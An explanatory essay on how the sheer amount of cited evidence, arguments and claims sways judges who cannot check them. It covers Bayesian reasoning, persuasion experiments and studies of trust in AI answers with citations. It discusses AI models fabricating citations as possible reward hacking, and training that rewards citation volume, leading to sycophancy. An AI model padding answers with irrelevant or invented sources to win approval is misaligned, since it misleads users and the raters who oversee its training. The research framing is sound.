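# Evidential volume: how the amount of cited evidence sways judges who cannot check it

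## What is evidential volume, and when should it move a judge?

Evidential volume is the amount of apparent support in an answer: its citations, charts, arguments, factual claims and length, counted whether or not any of it supports the answer. It matters whenever someone has to judge an answer they cannot check, such as a patient reading medical advice or a paid rater grading an AI system's output. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people weigh amounts of evidence. AI developers now have a practical reason to care, because they train their systems partly on the approval of such judges.

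Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks two AI systems whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. One says no and cites a single source, a national prescribing guideline. The other says a short course is fine and cites twenty papers. The first answer is right, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The twenty papers are real, competent trials of ibuprofen, but the participants took no blood thinner, so the papers are irrelevant to the question. The patient won't open any of the sources, so to them the second answer looks better researched.

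### Volume, support and correctness

Support is the degree to which a cited item would, if someone read it, make the claim attached to it more likely to be true. The second answer has a volume of twenty citations and almost no support, so counting citations doesn't measure support. Even a careful check of support doesn't quite settle whether an answer is right. Early trials can support a treatment that later, larger trials show to be useless, and a right answer can come with no sources at all.

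A count of citations doesn't even show that the cited items exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that an automated checker with web search examined 31,980 citations produced by AI models and judged 57% of the legal ones real, 34% of the academic ones and 27% of the medical ones. The legal figure is the least reliable, because the checker had no access to a case-law database and put less effort into those citations, and only one person labelled the sample used to validate the checker. At the medical rate, a list of twenty references would contain about five real ones, though the rate could be very different with other models and prompts.

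Answers without citations also have volume. One way to measure it is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. Like citations, claim density can serve as a heuristic cue, a surface feature that a reader uses as a shortcut for judging quality. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from features such as tone, confidence and crispness. The agenda leaves open whether similar signals exist for AI models working in expert domains.

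### Who judges, and what depends on the verdict

Here, a non-expert judge is a person or a weaker AI model that must rule on an answer without the knowledge, time or documents to verify it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a formal version. Each party has a capability, written κ, and its accuracy when working alone rises with κ. The judge has a lower κ than at least one of two advisers, and in the stricter version a lower κ than both. The formal version covers only missing knowledge, but a cardiologist with two minutes and no access to the journals may know as much as the adviser and still be a non-expert judge for that ruling.

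Such verdicts affect more than one answer because developers use them to train AI systems. Commonly, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human rater marks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores far more new answers than people could read, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. If raters favour answers with many references, the reward model can learn the same preference, and training can then reward references whether or not they help. The result may be a form of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to say what its user or evaluator will approve of, at the expense of truth. A later section discusses the evidence on how often training produces it.

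The difficulty grows when the model knows more than the rater. AISI gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether code will run just by reading it. It uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can't efficiently judge it. Researchers test possible remedies by pairing weak judges with strong advisers, and two formats recur in their work.

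In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the standard version, in which experimenters assign the answer and choose the correct one in half the cases. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Consultancy mostly serves as a baseline, a use that some researchers have criticised. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In some versions of either format, the advisers can see a source text that the judge cannot. An adviser may then offer a verified quote, a passage that software has confirmed appears word for word in the source. The software cannot check whether the passage supports the adviser's claim.

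### When a large count is good evidence

A judge who pays attention to volume isn't necessarily making a mistake. Whether an observation is evidence, and how strong, depends on a question that Greenberg and Travis M., in *How to sort evidence from B.S*, put in plain terms: how many times more likely is the observation if the claim is true than if it is false? The answer is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

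odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 2 to 1 are 67%. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and receives five independent items of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the answer is right as if it is wrong. The ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, so the odds become 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Under these conditions volume deserves a lot of trust, and a judge who ignored the fifth item would lose information. But a single item with a ratio of 32 would change the odds by the same amount, which is why one prescribing guideline can outweigh a page of weaker sources.

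Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sources are independent. If five news articles all repeat one press release, the first article has a ratio of 2 and the other four have a ratio of 1, because they would have appeared whether the press release was true or not. The judge should therefore stop at 67%. Philosophers who write on expert testimony have generalized this into the principle that experts who are not independent add nothing to one another's word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this is always true. In this calculation, a further source adds support if, given what the earlier sources have said, it is more likely to agree with them when they are right than when they are wrong. A second expert who reads the first one's report, and would have objected if it were bad, therefore still adds something.

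Selection misleads a judge more than copying does. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can choose which ones. If there are enough favourable signs to choose from, and the buyer updates on each as though it had arrived by chance, the arguer can make the buyer believe anything.

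A coin example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the point precise. A coin comes up heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

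- The speaker picked those three flips before seeing them. Each head then has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds are 8 to 1, and the probability is 89%.
- The speaker reports every head. The other seven flips were then tails, the odds are 1 to 16, and the probability is 6%.
- The speaker always reports exactly three heads, chosen at random from those available, if there are at least three. A coin that favours heads yields three or more in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time. The ratio is about 1.4 and the probability is 59%.

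The third rule most closely describes an adviser with a case to make. If the judge's five items came from an advocate who could have found five favourable items for either answer, the judge would have seen five items whichever answer was correct. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the judge's belief should stay at 50%, even if every item is true and, on its own, favours the answer.

In most real cases, the ratio falls between 32 and 1. The pseudonymous essayist dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that building a convincing argument takes work, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources will fail. Suppose an advocate can find five good items with probability 0.9 when the answer is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so belief should rise from 50% to 60%. A judge who treats the five items as independent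 discoveries will reach 97%. The two calculations use the same five items and differ only in how easily an advocate for a wrong answer is assumed to find them.

A judge can also learn from when an advocate stops. In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky argues that belief should rise as the arguer keeps talking and drop sharply when the arguer finishes, because no further points will come. Another commenter, g, said that the judge's final belief should rise if the case is better than a skilled advocate would make from evenly balanced evidence, and fall if it is worse. Twenty citations may meet that standard if a student found them in one afternoon at a library, but they don't if they come from a system that can attach twenty to any statement in a few seconds.

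This does not justify dismissing everything an interested party says. Yudkowsky warns against using the idea that way, since a true and relevant fact remains evidence after an advocate mentions it. But the warning helps a judge who can examine the fact. The warfarin patient has not read the twenty papers and has observed only that an AI system displayed twenty references beside its answer. For that patient, the relevant ratio is the probability that the system would display those references if its answer were right, divided by the probability that it would do so if its answer were wrong.

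Opposed advocates are one response to the problem. With two boxes and an arguer for each, every sign has somebody with a motive to mention it, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* rates the arrangement as almost as good as one curious inquirer. Courtroom procedure rests on this reasoning, which is also part of the appeal of debate over consultancy. But the judge has to be able to compare what the two sides put forward. If both can fill a page with citations and the judge can only count them, the counts cancel and the judge is back at even odds.

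### How people weigh amounts of evidence

Bayes' rule describes what a judge ought to do. The best-known account of how people depart from it when weighing the quantity of evidence is psychologists Griffin and Tversky's 1992 paper, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They separated the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme or lopsided it is, from its weight, meaning how much credence it deserves given the sample size or the reliability of the source. They claimed that people attend to strength first and then adjust too little for weight.

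In the main experiment, students were told that a spun coin landed on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. They then saw the results of several sets of spins. Tversky (1990) enclosed an early manuscript of the paper, which describes this method, with *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Five heads in five spins and eleven heads in seventeen spins both have a surplus of five, so both justify odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88% confidence, that the coin favours heads. The students' median confidence was 92.5% after the five spins and 64.5% after the seventeen.

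The students gave the larger sample too little credit, but that doesn't remove the worry about volume, because the larger sample included six tails. An answer with twenty favourable citations and no unfavourable ones is more like twenty heads in twenty spins. The proportion is as extreme as it can be, but the sample may lack weight in the other sense, the reliability of whoever supplied it. One of the paper's illustrations is a glowing letter of recommendation from someone who knows little about the candidate. Applying the theory to a stack of citations extends it, since nobody in the coin experiment chose which spins to show in order to persuade.

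Later work found a smaller effect. In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 111 people at Durham University, rolling real dice in front of them and inferring their beliefs from bets that could pay out. After allowing for people's dislike of risk, the average gap between equally informative samples was about 6 percentage points, against 20.6 in the original. In this version, every kind of sample moved people too little. This agrees with a broader review by the economist Benjamin, *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*. He found overwhelming evidence that people infer too little from fairly drawn samples, even small ones, and he calls the overreaction in the original coin study unusual.

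So there is more reason to suspect that people neglect how a body of evidence was gathered than that they overrate its size. Benjamin also cites work concluding that people tend to overlook selection and treat whatever sample they have as representative. A second coin study in the manuscript that Tversky enclosed points to a related weakness. Fifty students saw, among other samples, nine heads in twelve spins and judged how likely it was that the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct probability was 72% and the median answer 75%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct probability was 99.8%, but the median answer was only 80%. The students considered how well the evidence fitted the hypothesis in front of them but barely considered its fit with the rival. In the advocate example, whether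 the ratio is 32 or 1 depends entirely on how well the evidence fits the rival.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found something similar with general knowledge questions. Confidence appeared to depend on the amount and strength of the evidence for the answer a person had chosen. In a second experiment, participants picked an answer and then wrote down a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only listing reasons against the chosen answer brought confidence closer to accuracy. Because people thought of the reasons themselves, the correlation between confidence and the amount of evidence only suggests that the same might happen when an adviser supplies the reasons.

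### Measuring the effect of volume apart from correctness

In ordinary material, the better answers may also be the better documented ones, so readers who prefer heavily cited answers may partly be preferring accuracy. Their preference alone would not show that volume misleads them. To test that, an experimenter has to vary volume and correctness separately. The experimenter takes questions with known answers, writes a right and a wrong answer to each, and prepares every answer in a low-volume and a high-volume version. Judges see one version and accept or reject it. The added citations must be chosen as carefully as the answers, because if they support the right answers but are empty padding in the wrong ones, the comparison again mixes the effect of volume with the effect of support.

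For each level of volume, the results then need to include both the share of right answers that judges accept and the share of wrong answers they accept (the false positive rate). The invented figures below show why one number is not enough.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half the answers are right | Accuracy if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low volume | 70% | 40% | 65% | 68% |
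| High volume | 80% | 60% | 60% | 72% |

Judges trust the high-volume answers more, and they accept more of both the right and the wrong ones. Acceptance rises by ten percentage points for right answers and twenty for wrong ones. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the judges' accuracy therefore drops from 65% to 60%, and the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 64% to 57%. The change would still look like an improvement in a study that measured only average trust or only the acceptance of right answers.

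In the last column, where 80% of the answers are right, the same change in behaviour raises accuracy from 68% to 72%, because there are fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. The change leaves accuracy the same when two-thirds of the answers are right. Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge, and a reader can use the two acceptance rates to recompute it for any mix. The reader can also give more weight to one kind of error, which in the warfarin case would plainly be accepting a wrong answer.

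The share of bad work a reviewer catches can mislead unless we also know how much good work it rejects. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) measured both rates for weaker models auditing stronger coding agents. With one structured form of evidence, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the bad work but also rejected 62% of the good, so on an even mix it would have been right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Given results from officially running the code, it caught all of the bad work and rejected none of the good. The paper treats this as an upper bound, because a reviewer in practice would not have those results. Still, of three remedies, only changing the kind of evidence helped consistently across the reviewers tested. Using different reviewers and adding more votes did not.

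A crossed experiment artificially gives right and wrong answers equal volume. This sets the likelihood ratio of volume to 1, so any weight judges give it counts as error. Outside the experiment the ratio may be higher. Suppose right answers carry twenty citations 90% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time. A judge who sees twenty citations and moves from 50% to 60% confidence that the answer is right is behaving correctly, but the same habit would show up in the laboratory as a bias. To judge how much harm the habit does in practice, we also need to know how often wrong answers in actual use come with as many citations as right ones. That frequency can change quickly once a system can produce references with almost no effort.

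## Do more arguments and cited sources persuade people?

Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) asked people to imagine that they were jurors. The participants read one, four or seven arguments from each side, then rated how guilty the defendant was. According to Catapano's 2023 piece for managers, *15 reasons you should read this article!*, the defendant seemed guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments and less guilty when the defence did.

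This result alone doesn't show that the jurors were counting arguments. Seven arguments usually contain more information than one, so a juror who weighed each on its merits would also lean towards the side with more. To test whether number itself persuades, an experimenter has to add arguments that wouldn't sway a careful reader and see whether they sway a less careful one. Psychologists Petty and Cacioppo did this in 1984, in an experiment based on a theory of when people read carefully.

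### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, describe two ways a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, the person thinks about the arguments, relates them to what they already know and forms an opinion on the merits. On the peripheral route, a simple cue changes the person's opinion without that scrutiny. The cue might be an expert or attractive source, and the model's diagram also lists the number of arguments as a cue.

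These routes are the two ends of a scale. A person's place on it depends on their motivation, which is higher if the issue affects them, for example, and on their ability, which depends partly on how much they know about the subject and whether they are distracted. As motivation or ability falls, cues have more influence and arguments have less.

People who rely on cues may still be thinking hard. Petty and Cacioppo compare a student who has studied for a multiple-choice exam with one who hasn't. The unprepared student may think hard, but about exams in general, such as whether the first option is seldom right or the third has already been correct twice. A non-expert judge does something similar when they reason that a wrong answer is unlikely to come with twenty references.

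The theory also predicts that opinions formed from cues fade sooner and are easier to change with counterarguments. This is somewhat reassuring if the concern is what people believe a year later, but less so when a rater compares two AI answers and the developer records the choice immediately.

People may have learned from experience to treat the number of arguments as a sign of their strength. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that if people have generally found strong messages to be longer and more detailed than weak ones, they may learn a rule that length implies strength. The rule works as long as strong messages still tend to be longer. It is also easy to apply, because anyone can see how long a message is, whereas differences in quality often become clear only when someone assesses the content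 carefully.

O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, calls the two-process view an attractive general picture of how persuasive messages work, but not everyone accepts it. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue for a single route, in which cues and arguments alike serve as evidence for a conclusion. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, prefers a model based on Kahneman's account of limited but elastic attention. The dispute makes little practical difference for a judge who cannot assess the arguments, because their number is one of the few things about them that the judge can still use, whether it counts as a cue or as evidence.

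### Nine arguments against three

In the 1984 experiment, undergraduates read an editorial in favour of a campus policy. Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments (three or nine), their strength (strong or weak), and the students' involvement, or personal stake in the issue (high or low).

Nine arguments persuaded students with low involvement more than three did, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Nine strong arguments also persuaded highly involved students more than three did, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

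Involved students, who had a reason to read closely, liked the policy less after nine weak arguments than after three. Merit therefore cannot explain why the extra arguments persuaded the uninvolved students, who seem to have responded to the number itself.

Like the involved students, the warfarin patient from the previous section cares a great deal about the answer. But the patient can't assess twenty clinical trials, whereas any student can assess arguments about a campus policy. According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to evaluate a message may have to fall back on simple cues, such as the credibility of its source. If so, the patient should respond to volume much as an uninvolved student does. The 1984 experiment didn't test this prediction, because it varied how much students cared but not how able they were to judge the arguments.

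According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), Petty and Cacioppo called a message "strong" if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it, and "weak" if it produced mostly unfavourable ones. The labels therefore don't mean "true" and "false". O'Keefe complained in 1990 that this definition makes the theory hard to refute. If argument strength made no difference to careful readers, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments, not that the theory was wrong.

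In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) reported an experiment which suggested that "quality" in these studies mixes an argument's strength with its valence, which is roughly how attractive a consequence it promises. An argument classed as weak may therefore be sound but promise something people don't much want.

Involved readers turned against arguments that people find unconvincing when they think about them, but this may not protect them from invented evidence when they judge answers. An invented trial reporting a large benefit would probably produce favourable thoughts and so count as a strong argument. Nine such trials might persuade an involved reader more than three would.

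The result about the number of arguments also has little evidence to support it beyond the original experiment. Hardly anyone had replicated that study, so Jos Hornikx and Hans Hoeken started Radboud University's project *The quality and quantity of arguments*, which runs from June 2026 to June 2029. They plan two exact replications and two looser ones, followed by a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of all the replications.

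The finding about quality so far has more support than the claim that nine weak arguments persuade an inattentive reader more than three weak ones do. In an earlier experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that people's attitudes depended mainly on argument quality if the issue was personally relevant to them, and mainly on the source's expertise if it was not. Many later studies obtained consistent results, although often with Petty and Cacioppo's own materials.

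### What naming a source adds

Researchers have studied citations separately from arguments. O'Keefe (1998), in *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect*, gathered experiments that compared two versions of a message that gave the same information, where only one version named a source for at least some of it. Across 23 cases with 5,358 participants, naming sources made messages more persuasive, with an average correlation (r) of .064 (95% confidence interval .014 to .114). An r of 0 means no effect, and an r of 1 means that knowing which version someone read would perfectly predict how persuaded they were.

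A correlation of .064 is a very small effect. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, it would mean that the message persuaded 53.2% of those who saw the sources and 46.8% of those who did not, a gap of 6.4 percentage points. The confidence interval for that gap runs from 1.4 to 11.4 points. Most readers would reach the same verdict with or without the sources, and those who changed would mainly be people who were close to undecided.

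An effect of this size is also hard to detect. A single experiment would need roughly 1,900 participants to have an 80% chance of finding it, and the cases in the review averaged 233. With samples that small, some results would be expected to point the other way, as they did. But the results varied more than chance alone would produce, so the true effect probably differs from message to message. Some messages may have gained a lot from their citations while others gained nothing.

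The best evidence comes from the 13 cases in which the experimenters changed only whether sources were named, where the average correlation was .073. In the other ten, they also changed something else about the message, and often called the combined change "evidence". The average in those cases was .050, with a confidence interval that included zero. O'Keefe found no sign that citations were more persuasive when combined with other changes.

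Naming sources may raise the speaker's credibility more than it persuades people of the conclusion. In four cases that changed only the sources and measured the speaker's credibility, the correlation between naming sources and credibility was .169, though these cases had only 553 participants in total. If citations persuaded people by raising the speaker's credibility, speakers with low initial credibility should have gained the most from citing sources. O'Keefe saw no such pattern in the limited data and suggested that citations might strengthen belief in the argument directly.

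Cited sources could persuade readers in two ways. Readers might judge whether a source deserves trust, in which case a poor one would make the argument less convincing. Or they might take the mere mention of a source as a sign that the argument is sound, in which case even a poor one would help. A long list of irrelevant references could mislead a judge who reads in the second way.

The experiments in the review can't settle whether citing sources persuades people regardless of the sources' quality, because most used sources that participants probably regarded as credible. The few that used poor sources had conflicting results. Luchok and McCroskey's (1978) results suggested that citing poor sources was worse than citing none, while Cronin (1972) found that citing sources of low credibility was more persuasive than citing none. When a source is good, a reader who gives the claim more credit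 is often right to do so, so part of the small average effect may reflect sound judgement.

The review compared messages that named their sources with messages that didn't. It did not test whether twenty sources persuade more than five, so its average effect can't be multiplied by the number of sources cited. Each further citation could have a smaller, larger or even negative effect.

### When weak arguments dilute strong ones

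Each message in the 1984 experiment contained either strong arguments or weak ones, but most real answers contain both. Several researchers have found that the weak arguments can make a mixed message less persuasive. Friedrich and colleagues (1996) varied how many strong and how many weak arguments appeared in a message proposing comprehensive exams for final-year students. The weak arguments reduced how much participants changed their attitudes. Participants' lists of their thoughts suggested that they had combined their favourable and unfavourable reactions into a single judgement.

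Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2016), in *"Top 10" reasons*, found the same problem in lists written by experts. Government agencies and a non-profit organization had listed ten reasons to quit smoking, vote or exercise, mixing mildly strong reasons with very strong ones. Across four studies, readers found the full lists less persuasive than shorter ones with only the strongest reasons. The experts had apparently assumed that each extra reason would help, as many other people do. When Catapano asked 249 people online whether a high or a low number of arguments would persuade more, 59% chose the high number.

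Psychologists explain dilution by supposing that people average the arguments they read instead of adding them up. An argument weaker than the rest then lowers the overall impression, whereas any argument in favour would help if people added. Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), tested the two possibilities in four experiments in Germany. In each, some participants read one strong argument for a proposal and others read the same argument with three or four weaker ones. The table shows how strong people rated the added arguments and how favourable participants were towards the proposal, both on scales from 1 to 5.

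| Proposal | Average strength of the added arguments | Attitude after the strong argument alone | Attitude after the strong argument plus the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.2 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway line | 2.8 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 2.3 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Health check, with weak additions | 1.6 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Health check, with moderate additions | 3.4 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

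Adding arguments to a strong one helped when people rated the added arguments above the midpoint of the scale and hurt when they rated them below it. Neither summing the arguments' strengths nor plain averaging accounts for this. If people had summed, the weak arguments would have helped a little, and if they had averaged, the moderate arguments would have hurt, since they were also weaker than the strong one.

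Obermaier and Koch had intended the additions in the cultural centre experiment to be weak, and suggested only afterwards that participants had found them moderately strong. They then tested that explanation in the health check experiment, and the results supported it. For that test, they chose arguments whose strength a separate group of students had rated. However, each group had only 36 to 62 people, and the weak arguments always came first, so a different order might change the result.

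These results are hard to reconcile with those of the 1984 experiment. Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students were persuaded by extra arguments of any quality. Obermaier and Koch chose unfamiliar topics in which participants also had little stake, but their readers reacted badly to extra arguments that were clearly weak. Inattentive readers are therefore not always impressed by additional arguments. One possible reason for the difference is that the 1984 students who read weak arguments had no strong one to compare them with.

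Dilution can protect judges from padded answers only if they notice which arguments are weak, and in these experiments that was easy to do without expertise. The strong argument for renovating the swimming pool was a large cut in energy use and air pollution, and one of the weak ones was a roof over the entrance.

The warfarin patient is in a different position, because only someone who reads the twenty ibuprofen trials would discover that they are irrelevant. Each trial probably looks at least moderately strong to the patient, and moderately strong additions did make Obermaier and Koch's messages more persuasive.

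### Expertise against bias

A long list of arguments can also change what readers think of the writer. Catapano, Hussein and Tormala proposed that it makes the writer seem more knowledgeable, which makes the message more persuasive, but also more biased, which makes it less persuasive.

In their first experiment, 369 people saw an Instagram story that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of cold-brew coffee. Those who saw nine rated the writer as more expert and more biased. They liked the brand slightly more but were no more interested in trying it. The researchers estimated that the extra arguments helped the brand by making the writer seem more expert and hurt it by making the writer seem more biased. They measured these perceptions but did not manipulate them, so the estimates are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between three and nine arguments.

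In the second experiment, 374 participants read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, but this time had no overall effect on attitudes to the restaurant, interest in trying it or interest in hearing from the reviewer again. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one O'Keefe found for naming sources.

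A third experiment, with 969 participants, tested every number of reviews from one to ten. Perceived expertise and perceived bias both rose with the second review. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and on average they thought about three would be too many. Catapano concludes that people become suspicious when someone exceeds what is normal for the setting, and suggests that the norm may be higher for an editorial or a pitch at a meeting.

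This explanation makes it harder to apply the restaurant results to long answers, because giving ten reasons in one review isn't odd in the way that posting ten separate reviews of one restaurant is. The coffee experiment is a closer match because all the arguments appeared in one message, and in that experiment the larger number of arguments did slightly improve attitudes.

*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) is the academic version of this work, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. It describes the negative perception as persuasive intent instead of bias, meaning that readers of many arguments think the writer is trying harder to persuade them. It again finds little or no overall benefit from extra arguments. But many arguments have a clear positive effect when readers care most about expertise, and a clear negative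 effect when they care most that the writer isn't trying to persuade them.

On this account, an AI system's long answer to a medical question could be more persuasive than a long restaurant recommendation, because the patient wants expertise above all and may not suspect a chatbot of having anything to sell. Users may also be so used to long, detailed replies that a large number of claims doesn't seem excessive to them. The later experiments on claim density in AI conversations are especially relevant to this possibility.

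## Do people trust AI answers more when they carry more citations?

O'Keefe's review found that naming sources makes a message very slightly more persuasive. It couldn't show whether ten sources persuade more than one, or whether the sources have to be any good. AI answers make both questions easier to test, because an experimenter can attach different links to the same text.

Readers might trust an answer more because it has any citation at all, because it has many, or because its citations support what it says. If only the presence of a citation matters, a twentieth reference adds no trust, but one irrelevant link helps a wrong answer as much as a good source would. If the number also matters, an AI system can keep gaining trust by adding links that nobody reads. Trust depends on the evidence only if readers respond to whether the citations support the answer.

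### No citations, one or five

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, looked at all three effects in one experiment. They recruited 303 people online and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and hovering over a number showed a web address.

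Some participants saw "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. These pages were relevant but did not necessarily support the answer. Other participants saw random citations, taken from earlier participants' questions. After each answer, everyone rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with either number of citations than with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and politics, having citations added 0.39 points to trust, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

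The paper's abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the reported tests give this only weak support. The one direct comparison between random citations and none includes answers with random citations only if the participant had checked them. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Taken at face value, the two regression figures imply that random citations added about a tenth of a point across all answers, but the paper doesn't test that difference.

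The analysis also appears to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, since the published analysis code doesn't adjust for repeated ratings. Someone who rates generously tends to do so all ten times, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten from different people. If ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person, the true standard error is roughly √(1 + 9ρ) times the reported one. The effect of having citations stays significant as long as ρ is below about 0.44. The difference between random and valid citations stops being significant once ρ passes about 0.16, which would be a low correlation for ten ratings made by one person on the same scale within 15 minutes.

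Another reason to doubt the difference between random and valid citations is that participants rarely checked them. They hovered over a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). On the rest, they saw only bracketed numbers and couldn't tell where the links led. If the whole gap of 0.27 points came from the tenth of answers that people checked, the gap among those answers would have to be about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so checked answers with valid ones would have to average more than 10, the top of the scale. A participant who found one irrelevant link might have distrusted later answers too, but the researchers looked for such a drop and didn't find it. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the people in each group.

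The same problem makes the result about the number of citations less certain. If ρ is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between five citations and one runs from about −0.31 to 0.45 points. The first citation added 0.37, so the experiment can't rule out that four more would add just as much.

Participants who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. But the data can't show whether doubt made people check or whether what they found made them doubt. People who saw more citations were also more likely to check. Of the 101 who saw five, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one.

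### Votes for answers with more citations

A much larger dataset suggests that the number of citations does matter. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where two anonymous AI systems with web search answered a user's question side by side, and the user could vote for the better answer. They collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI system a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict which system will win. The researchers added a term for the difference in citations:

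log-odds that A beats B = (A's score − B's score) + β × (normalized difference in number of citations)

The estimate of β was 0.209, so a difference of one unit on the normalized scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.23. In an otherwise even contest, the answer with more citations would have a 55% chance of winning. The coefficient for answer length was 0.334, which corresponds to a 58% chance. Since each system has its own score, the result doesn't just reflect better systems citing more. In fact, models that reason at length before answering did well in the votes but cited fewer sources than similar models that don't.

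For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had an AI model match each claim with its cited page and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Votes rose with the number of supporting citations (0.285) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but this may be because they were too rare to give a precise estimate.

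When the researchers inspected the irrelevant citations, they found that many came close to supporting the claim. The cited page covered a related topic, or the claim went slightly further than the page did. A voter could open such a link and still not see the problem.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, which is one reason their result on the number of citations can differ from that of a randomised trial. On Search Arena, answers with more citations usually have more content too. A system that retrieves more pages can cover more of the question, and voters may like the coverage. The estimate for citations also appears to come from a model that didn't adjust for answer length. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by adding links to answers that were already written.

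The same point applies to the irrelevant citations. The researchers counted claim-citation pairs, so an answer with more irrelevant pairs also made more claims. If voters like answers that make more claims, supporting and irrelevant pairs would have similar coefficients even if nobody looked at the citations.

But the votes could also reflect a real effect that the trial missed. A voter on Search Arena sees two answers together and can notice that one has eight references and the other three. Each participant in the trial saw the same number of citations ten times, with nothing to compare it to. The trial's answers were also only three sentences long, so a single citation may have seemed enough. Answers on Search Arena averaged 168 words for simple factual questions and 393 for requests for analysis, where the effect of citations was largest. The effect was not significant for practical guidance.

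The raters whose choices train reward models also often compare two answers. If people respond to the number of citations mainly when they can compare answers, studies that have them rate one answer at a time would understate the effect of citations on training.

### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether including references affects trust, using a larger sample. In their preregistered experiment, 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 785 people saw the answers with reference links, and another of 814 saw the same text without links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

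References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. Both effects are small. For comparison, highlighting statements in colour to show how certain they were lowered trust by 0.157 points.

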